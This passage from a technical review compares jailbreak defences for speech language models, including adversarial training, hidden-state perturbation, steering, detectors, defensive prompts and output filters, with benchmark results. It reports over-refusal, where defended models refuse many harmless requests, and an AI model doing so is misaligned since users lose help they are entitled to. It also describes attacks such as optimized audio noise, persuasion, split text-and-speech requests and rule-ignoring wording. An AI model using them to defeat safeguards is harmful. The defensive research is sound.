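The large model was least safe when trained with the smallest amount of harmless speech (25 hours), and was then far less safe than the model with ordinary safety fine-tuning. This is surprising because less harmless speech means a larger share of refusals in training, which might be expected to make the model safer. Alexos and colleagues don't explain the result. Perhaps the model memorized the small dataset and became worse at understanding speech in general, since its share of relevant answers was also lowest with 25 hours (77%, compared with 86% with 150 hours). Adversarial training with the wrong mix of data can make a model less safe than leaving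 that training out.

For the small model, 50 hours worked best, and the researchers suspect that a larger mix led to overfitting. That pattern could easily be chance. The model gave 22 safe answers out of 66 (33.3%) with 50 hours and 13 (19.7%) with 150 hours, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 29 percentage points. The 33.3% is also probably a little high, because it is the best of three results on the same test questions. With 150 hours, the amount listed for the baseline, the gain over safety fine-tuning is 12 points instead of 26, with an interval from about 1 to 24.

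### Problems with the comparison

The main result for the large model also comes from only 66 questions. The model gave 47 safe answers (71.2%) with adversarial training and 32 (48.5%) without it. The gain is 22.7 points, with a rough 95% interval from 6 to 39, so adversarial training very probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Both models answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question might narrow the interval, but the paper gives only totals.

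The automatic judge's 65% recall adds to the uncertainty. If that figure held for every model, the large model's true rates of unsafe answers would be about 44% with adversarial training and 79% with safety fine-tuning, which would make the gain larger. But the same correction puts the small model's rate after adversarial training at an impossible 103%, so in that case the judge must have caught more of the unsafe answers or flagged some safe ones. The 65% is also imprecise because it comes from 100 responses, each labeled by one person. The comparison is fair only if the judge made similar mistakes for both models.

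The two models may have differed in more than the attack. According to the paper's description of training, the baseline received only harmful recordings in its last 100 epochs. The table of results lists 150 hours of harmless speech for it, but this may refer to the earlier stage that produced the base model. If so, the adversarially trained model had 50 more epochs of harmless speech, and the experiment on data amounts suggests that harmless speech can matter a great deal. A better control would alternate harmful and harmless epochs in the same way but leave out the perturbations.

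A more serious gap is that Alexos and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal. They report the share of relevant answers only for harmful questions, and they modeled their judge on the one in *SpeechGuard*, which counted refusals as relevant. A model that refused every question could therefore score 100% on both safety and relevance. The harmless epochs make that unlikely, but the model could still have become noticeably more reluctant to answer harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to get into your own locked car.

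The test attack was very close to the training attack. Both used PGD with a step size of 0.001 and a compliant opening as the target, and for the large model both took 50 steps. The test questions came from the same collections and synthesizers as the training questions. The experiment didn't cover human speakers, persuasive stories, emotional voices, spoken answers or perturbations with a different target.

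Even the strength of the attack is hard to judge. *SpeechGuard* jailbroke a closely related FLAN-T5 model with more than 90% of its recordings, using steps of 0.00001. Alexos and colleagues used steps five times as large, though at most half as many, and got unsafe answers from their fine-tuned model less than 19% of the time. They also report that the perturbations stayed more than 50 decibels below the speech. But if audio values run from −1 to 1, as is usual, a single step of 0.001 would put the perturbation only about 40 decibels below typical speech. A different audio scale would explain both the low success rate and the reported decibel gap, and would mean that the strongest attack was weaker than its step size suggests. The low success rate could also be due to differences in the models' training or in the wording of the target.

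### What the attack costs

The inner problem takes most of the extra computing. Each attack step needs a forward pass through the whole model to compute the loss and a backward pass to find how changes to the audio affect that loss. Attacking four hours of speech with 50 steps takes about as much computing as training on 200 hours.

For the large model, an attacked epoch and a harmless epoch together process the equivalent of 354 hours of speech: 200 for the attack, 4 for learning the refusals and 150 for the harmless speech. Without the attack, they would process 154 hours, so the attack makes this training take about 2.3 times as much computation. The increase is manageable because the researchers attack only the harmful recordings. Over 100 epochs, 50 of each kind, training processes 17,700 hours of speech, compared with 400 for safety fine-tuning on the harmful recordings alone.

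Adversarial training takes more computing as the model and the amount of harmful speech grow. A pass through a model with ten times as many parameters takes roughly ten times as much computing. A developer who wanted to cover more kinds of request, more languages and several attacks would need far more than four hours of harmful recordings.

### Perturbing hidden states instead

Researchers working on text models have found a way to solve the inner problem with less computation. Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't change it by a tiny amount. R2D2, an early method, searches for a string of tokens that defeats the model, and a single search can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. Xhonneux and colleagues instead perturb the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. Embeddings can change smoothly, so ten gradient steps are enough. The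 whole training process needed 299 times less computation than R2D2's.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturb hidden states deeper in the model. If h_θ(x) stands for the hidden states at a chosen layer and g_θ for the rest of the model, the inner problem becomes

δ* = argmin_δ L(g_θ(h_θ(x) + δ), y_harmful), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

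The limit ε keeps the perturbation from replacing the request. The outer step trains the model to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under that perturbation. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers spread through the model, only at the positions of the request. They also trained on harmless conversations to preserve the model's other abilities.

The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B, a text model. The last column shows the results for combined perturbations of the embeddings and the hidden states.

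| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request reworded by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Answer already begun for the model | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| String of tokens found by search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many harmful examples plus such a string | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

None of these attacks was part of the training, so the protection carried over to unfamiliar ones. This kind of evidence is missing for speech. Training with the perturbations took about nine times as much compute as refusal training alone, while R2D2, tested on an older Llama model, took more than 6,500 times as much. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. However, the researchers found ways to jailbreak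 it by hand.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains why shifting vectors inside a model during training could protect it against attacks written in ordinary words. For a simplified kind of language model, it proves an upper bound on the error under attack that falls as the perturbations used in training get larger. This result supports the approach, but the proof doesn't cover full-size models.

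Over-refusal remains a risk. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 often refused harmless requests. Earlier tests did not detect this because they measured usefulness without the chat format used for real requests.

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, found the same problem in a newer method. Their method gives more weight to the training examples that the model handles worst, in proportion to exp(loss / t), so a smaller t favors those examples more strongly. If two examples have losses of 2 and 0.5, the harder one gets 82% of the weight at t = 1 but only 54% at t = 10. One version reduced the average attack success rate on Llama 3 8B from 6.25% to zero, but the model's score on 40 simple harmless requests fell to 65%. Another version, which recalculates the strength of the weighting at every step, reduced the attack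 success rate to 4.5% and kept the model about as useful as before.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that an eight-step attack on hidden states takes about two-thirds of the computing in this kind of training. They computed the perturbations on a slimmed-down copy of the model and trained far fewer weights, which together reduced the computing per step by 29.6% with a moderate loss of robustness. They worked with text classifiers, which include the moderation models that check requests and responses. Attackers can target detectors too, so developers may also want to train detectors this way.

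### From text to current speech models

Perturbing hidden states instead of the input would save much less computation in speech models than it did in text models. A waveform can be changed smoothly, so attacking it needs no search through tokens. Perturbing hidden states would avoid running the audio encoder at every step, but the encoder is usually much smaller than the language model. Cutting the attack from 50 steps to 10 would save more, and a developer could try that on the waveform as well.

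Perturbing hidden states is worthwhile mainly because it might protect against more kinds of attack. A hiss, an unusual accent and a misleading story all change the language model's vectors, so training against any small change in those vectors might help with all three. The size limit on these changes is hard to choose. A small limit won't cover a barely audible hiss if the encoder turns it into a large change in its output. A limit that is too large covers changes that no real sound could cause, and may make the model too cautious. To choose the limit, a developer could first attack some recordings and measure how far the hidden states move.

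Little of this work has been done on speech. A survey by Feng and colleagues from May 2026 lists three defenses that train the speech model itself, and only the one by Alexos and colleagues uses adversarial training. The other two are the reshaping method and SEA, both described in the previous section.

SEA is close to adversarial training, but Lu and colleagues optimize its vectors to represent harmful content rather than to defeat a refusal, and they do so only once, before training begins. To turn SEA into adversarial training, a developer would optimize the vectors to elicit a compliant answer and recompute them as the model changed. At SEA's 12 seconds per example, one pass through Alexos and colleagues' 6,600 harmful recordings would take 22 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

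*Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) describes a method that perturbs embeddings while training multimodal models. It reports effective protection against white-box attacks in tests with six kinds of attack on six models. Feng and colleagues don't list it among the defenses for speech models.

*AnchorPrompt* (2026) is the closest work on newer speech models and covers Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3. It trains a soft prompt, a short sequence of learned vectors placed after the encoded audio, on clean and perturbed inputs. When an attacker inserted misleading text or audio, the soft prompt made all three models more accurate on every benchmark and kept their answers closer to the ones they gave without the attack. A written instruction didn't match these gains. On clean inputs, accuracy rose in six of nine combinations of model and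 benchmark and fell by at most 1.2 percentage points in the others.

These tests measured whether the models answered ordinary questions correctly, not whether they refused harmful ones. The results suggest that training on perturbed inputs is practical for models of this generation. Whether it would also keep them refusing harmful requests under attack is still an open question. Answering it would require testing the trained model on harmful requests, using attacks designed against it, and counting how often it refuses harmless ones.

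## How the defences compare in common tests

Some defences make a speech model refuse more often without retraining it, by changing the audio, the hidden states or the instructions each time the model runs. They are easy to set up, so safety fine-tuning and adversarial training are worth the extra work only if they perform better. Three research groups have compared defences under shared conditions, and several defences did much worse in those tests than in the papers that introduced them.

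### Defenses that need no retraining

Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, try to undo a perturbation inside the model. They run the model on a clean recording x and on the perturbed version x + δ, and measure how much each neuron's activation A changes on average over the L positions in the sequence:

Δᵢ = (1/L) Σₙ |Aᵢ(xₙ + δₙ) − Aᵢ(xₙ)|.

Activation patching overwrites the activations of the most affected neurons, such as the top 5%, with those from a clean version of the recording. An operator wouldn't have a clean version of an attacker's recording, so a real system would have to approximate one with a denoiser. The method also triples the computing needed for each answer.

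Without a defense, Qwen2-Audio responded safely to 20.5% of the perturbed requests. Patching its language model raised this to between 96% and 99%, and conversation quality stayed at about 6.8 out of 10. But Djanibekov and colleagues measured safety using the real clean recordings, and Qwen2-Audio had resisted all of those requests before they added the perturbation. Patching in enough clean activations was therefore almost bound to restore the refusals. A denoiser alone raised safe responses to 99.2%, and white noise raised them to between 96% and 99%. Patching preserved conversation quality better than either, since quality fell to 6.3 with the denoiser and below 6 with noise.

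Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, add a perturbation of their own. They use PGD, the usual attack method, to compute one fixed pattern that makes refusals more likely, and add it to the spectrogram of every request. To keep the speech intelligible, they change only 48 of the 128 frequency bands. They choose the bands with the highest scores

s = g_refuse / (g_speech + ε),

where g_refuse measures how strongly a band affects refusals, g_speech measures how strongly it affects speech recognition, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A band with values of 0.6 and 0.2 scores about 3, while one with 0.6 and 1.2 scores only 0.5. Qwen2-Audio got 6.9% of words wrong without the pattern, 8.7% with it, and 26.9% when the pattern covered every band.

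Across four models and six attacks, ALMGuard lowered the average attack success rate from 41.6% to 14.6%. It worked best against optimized noise. For AdvWave, an attack that appends such noise to the request, the rate fell from 53.5% to 4.6%. Against persuasive wording, the rate fell only from 41.2% to 36.0%.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SARSteer*, push the model's hidden states toward refusal:

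1. Run the model on 100 harmful spoken requests, once as they are and once with the typed sentence "I cannot assist with that." added. Subtract the average hidden states to get a refusal vector, v.
2. Run it on 100 harmless requests worded much like the harmful ones, and find the ten directions in which their hidden states vary most. These form the columns of a matrix U.
3. Remove the part of v that lies along those directions: v′ = v − UUᵀv.
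4. Add 0.1 v′ to the hidden states for every later request.

If v were (0.6, 0.8) and the harmless requests varied mainly along (1, 0), v′ would be (0, 0.8). The third step is meant to keep the push from affecting harmless requests.

On one set of harmful questions, SARSteer reduced Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers from 51.6% to 10.8%. Lin and colleagues also report that the balanced refusal rate, which averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests not refused, rose from 70% to 80%. Over-refusal could still have increased, because the undefended model refused 62% of the harmful requests and 21.6% of the harmless ones, and a model that refused 90% and 30% respectively would score 80%.

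The simplest defense is a defensive prompt, a written instruction to refuse harmful requests. Lin and colleagues adapted two that other researchers had written for models that process images. The stronger one raised Qwen2-Audio's refusals of harmful requests from 62% to 90%, but it also raised refusals of similarly worded harmless requests from 21.6% to 63.6%. On AIR-Bench, whose questions don't resemble harmful requests, refusals rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%, so a developer who checked only a general benchmark like this one would miss the increase in refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful.

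### Ten models under the same attacks

Feng and colleagues tested VoiceSHIELD (the request detector described earlier) and a defensive prompt on ten open models. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, all in synthetic speech. The table gives average attack success rates, with over-refusal in the last row.

| | No defense | VoiceSHIELD | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
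| Typical jailbreak wording | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Best of 20 voices and languages | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Best of 20 audio edits | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Average | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The averages include the plain requests. For the five attacks alone, they are 28.0%, 19.0% and 7.7%.

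VoiceSHIELD stopped nearly all attacks that used typical jailbreak wording, which tells the model to ignore its rules. Its makers trained it to detect similar wording. It made almost no difference when the attacker tried 20 versions of a request in different voices and languages and needed only one to succeed. A defence against repeated attempts has to stop nearly every version, because even if each had only an independent 3% chance of success, 46% of requests would succeed at least once.

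The defensive prompt was much more effective against these attacks, but it made the models refuse almost half of the harmless requests. The prompt already included an instruction to answer harmless educational, fictional and safety questions about sensitive subjects, so better wording may not be enough to prevent these refusals.

The averages conceal large differences between models. For MiDashengLM, the prompt cut average attack success from 32.0% to 10.7% while over-refusal rose from 5% to 14%. VoiceSHIELD was worse on both counts, at 21.3% and 22%. For Voxtral Small, the same prompt raised over-refusal from 1% to 51%, and the success rate of requests placed among harmless tasks rose from 39% to 50%. An operator would have to test a prompt on the model that will use it.

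VoiceSHIELD took 0.136 seconds to check each request. If the check had to finish before the smaller Qwen3.5-Omni model started its answer, the model's 0.235-second delay would grow by more than half. Blocked requests finished sooner than usual because the model did not answer them.

The prompt added no separate step and appeared to shorten the total time for answered requests from 6.3 to 4.5 seconds. That comparison is weak because Feng and colleagues included only requests that all ten models answered, which left 23 requests without a defence and two with the prompt.

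### Published defenses on one model

Liao and colleagues compared their gated defense, AEGIS, with six alternatives on Qwen2-Audio. These included representation reshaping, the fine-tuning method that moves hidden states toward or away from refusal, and OmniSteer, another trained defense. The first three columns give the share of unsafe responses on each jailbreak benchmark, and the last gives the change in over-refusal in percentage points.

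| Defense | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Change in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 16.7% | 42.5% | 0 |
| Reshaping | 11.6% | 26.3% | 38.7% | +11.3 |
| OmniSteer | 12.2% | 17.0% | 43.0% | +0.8 |
| ALMGuard | 13.1% | 22.7% | 43.6% | +12.0 |
| SARSteer | 4.4% | 6.1% | 26.9% | +41.6 |
| Whisper transcription first | 12.2% | 31.1% | 3.2% | +1.4 |
| Defensive prompt | 9.7% | 27.0% | 33.9% | +12.0 |
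| AEGIS | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | +5.3 |

OmniSteer had almost no effect. ALMGuard did slightly worse than no defense on two benchmarks and clearly worse on the third. Reshaping and the defensive prompt helped a little on two benchmarks but made the model less safe on the JALMBench recordings.

SARSteer was the only alternative that clearly reduced unsafe responses on all three. However, Qwen2-Audio already refused 36.8% of the harmless test requests, and an increase of 41.6 points brought that to 78%. Those requests are deliberately difficult, but an assistant that refused so many of them would probably also refuse the driver's question about the locked car.

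Transcribing the audio first had the most uneven effect. It nearly eliminated unsafe responses to SACRED-Bench's dialogues but nearly doubled them on JALMBench. Perhaps a written dialogue made the harmful request easier to recognize, while clean text made some of the other disguised requests easier to follow.

AEGIS did best by a wide margin, even though each of its figures comes from a version trained without the benchmark it was tested on. But its developers made the comparison, and they knew best how to train and tune it.

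### Prompts and output filters on twelve models

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three defensive prompts and two filters that check the text of the answer, using 12 models, including GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and eight kinds of attack. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and an attack counted as successful if the rating was at least 4. The table shows average attack success rates for plain requests, for each of three attacks, and for the plain requests and all eight attacks combined.

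| Defense | Plain request | Request split between text and speech | Persuasion, 40 versions | AdvWave | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 88.9% | 90.4% | 96.2% | 53.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 filter | 0.4% | 72.9% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 35.7% |
| Azure filter | 12.6% | 81.8% | 84.2% | 80.6% | 43.1% |
| JailbreakBench prompt | 11.9% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 84.4% | 43.7% |
| FigStep prompt | 9.2% | 80.2% | 74.6% | 78.6% | 40.5% |
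| AdaShield prompt | 9.4% | 60.2% | 57.2% | 75.9% | 34.1% |

The AdaShield prompt had the lowest average, slightly ahead of the Llama Guard 3 filter. But AdaShield lowered accuracy on spoken multiple-choice questions by up to 6.3%, while the filters had almost no effect on it. Peng and colleagues therefore prefer filters for practical use.

None of the five defences stopped the strongest attacks, but they made those attacks take more effort. When an attack that makes repeated attempts got past Llama Guard, it needed on average more than twice as many attempts as with no defence. That would help a service that limits how often a user can try.

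Llama Guard's results also show why an operator can't assume that a filter fails independently of the model. It removed about 98% of the successful attacks that used plain requests, which the models usually refused anyway, but only 18% of those that split the request between text and speech, which the models usually answered. The attacker made one attempt per request in both cases, so repeated attempts don't explain the difference. With the filter in place, 73% of split requests still succeeded, whereas multiplying the models' failure rate on those requests by the filter's miss rate on plain ones would predict about 2%.

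### Why the same defense gets different results

The name AdvWave refers to different attacks in two papers. Jin and colleagues tested one that adds optimized noise to the recording, while Peng and colleagues tested one that uses GPT-4o to repeatedly rewrite the request's wording. The noise attack succeeded 4.6% of the time against ALMGuard, but that is little evidence of how ALMGuard would handle the rewriting attack, which succeeded 96.2% of the time against undefended models.

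The tests also use different judges to decide which responses are unsafe. Liao and colleagues used Llama Guard 3. In Peng and colleagues' tests of split requests, the same classifier passed most of the answers that GPT-4o rated harmful. The JALMBench recordings in the AEGIS comparison include split requests, so the unsafe rates there may be too low for every defence, including AEGIS.

Undefended Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe responses to 12.6% of AJailBench in the AEGIS comparison and 48.8% in the paper by Lin and colleagues, who developed SARSteer. Lin and colleagues used a different judge and a sample of 200 recordings, although their exact figure, 48.76%, can't be a share of 200 and may come from another sample. SARSteer reduced unsafe responses by almost the same proportion in both tests, 63% in Lin and colleagues' and 65% in the AEGIS comparison, so its benefit against these attacks seems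 real even though the absolute rates disagree.

Some researchers count refusals by searching for set phrases, which takes little compute but is crude. Lin and colleagues' list includes "avoid" and "It's important to note", so a helpful answer telling a driver to avoid scratching the paint would count as a refusal. Djanibekov and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the response contained a phrase such as "Sure" or "Here" and none of the phrases typical of refusals. A nonsensical response would usually count as safe under that rule. One of their defenses, which adds a constant to a few neurons in the audio encoder, scored 100%, but the model then got 86% of the words wrong when transcribing ordinary speech.

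Results also depend on who sets up the defence. Liao and colleagues retrained the rival methods on their own data, which makes the comparison more even but changes the methods. SARSteer, for example, protects harmless requests by removing directions it finds in examples of them. Lin and colleagues chose examples that closely resembled the harmful requests, while the AEGIS data also included general instructions. Directions from the AEGIS data may protect borderline requests less well, which could explain some of the extra over-refusal.

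Lin and colleagues also had to adapt the defences they compared against. One baseline moved hidden states from the average for harmful requests toward the average for harmless ones, and it raised Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers from 51.6% to 84.0%. They attribute the failure to differences between audio and text. But Foo and Lee found that removing the difference between harmful and harmless requests can itself stop a model from refusing, so this baseline may have been a poor choice from the start.

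These comparisons arguably test the weaker methods under conditions they weren't designed for. ALMGuard targets optimized noise, but the JALMBench and SACRED-Bench recordings in the AEGIS comparison use other kinds of attack. The ALMGuard paper had already shown that the defence lowered the success rate of persuasive speech against Qwen2-Audio only from 47.6% to 46.2%. The reshaping method's developers tested it on plainly harmful questions, without jailbreaks. The AdaShield and FigStep prompts come from work on images. SPIRIT appears in none of the three comparisons, so they neither support nor contradict its 99%.

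These objections explain the poor results, but the results still matter because an operator can't choose which attacks users will try. A defense against one kind of attack also has to work alongside other defenses without weakening them.

### What the common tests leave out

None of the three comparisons includes an attacker who computes audio specifically to defeat the defence. Some of their attacks make many attempts, but that is a weaker test. In Jin and colleagues' experiment on LLaMA-Omni, AdvWave succeeded 78.1% of the time with no defence and 2.9% with ALMGuard. But when the attacker included ALMGuard's pattern while computing the noise, the defence lowered the success rate by 11.9%, so about two-thirds of the attacks still worked. Attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against the other defences they tried. Djanibekov and colleagues computed their attacks before adding the defence,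 so SPIRIT's results don't cover this case. Lin and colleagues did test SARSteer against several adaptive attacks and report that it remained robust.

The tests also include almost no recorded human speech. Peng and colleagues had six people read some of the harmful requests aloud, and the models gave harmful answers about as often as they did to synthetic speech (21.5% and 22.1%). This suggests that clear human speech doesn't weaken refusals much. But they ran this test without defenses, so it doesn't show whether VoiceSHIELD would work on a driver calling from a noisy roadside, or whether ALMGuard's pattern would leave that driver's words intelligible.

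All three comparisons score only the words of the answer, so a model that refused every harmful request but copied the user's voice would get a perfect safety score. The tests also don't cover full-duplex conversation.

The largest gap for a developer choosing between detection and training is that nobody tested them together. None of the comparisons include Alexos and colleagues' adversarially trained models, and neither Feng and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues combined a detector with a safety-trained version of the same model. A proper test would run the same attacks on the original model and the trained model, each with and without the detector. Suppose the detector caught 80% of the original model's harmful answers, and training alone reduced attack success to 20%. If 12% of attacks still succeeded against the combination, the detector would have caught only 40% of the harmful answers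 that remained after training.
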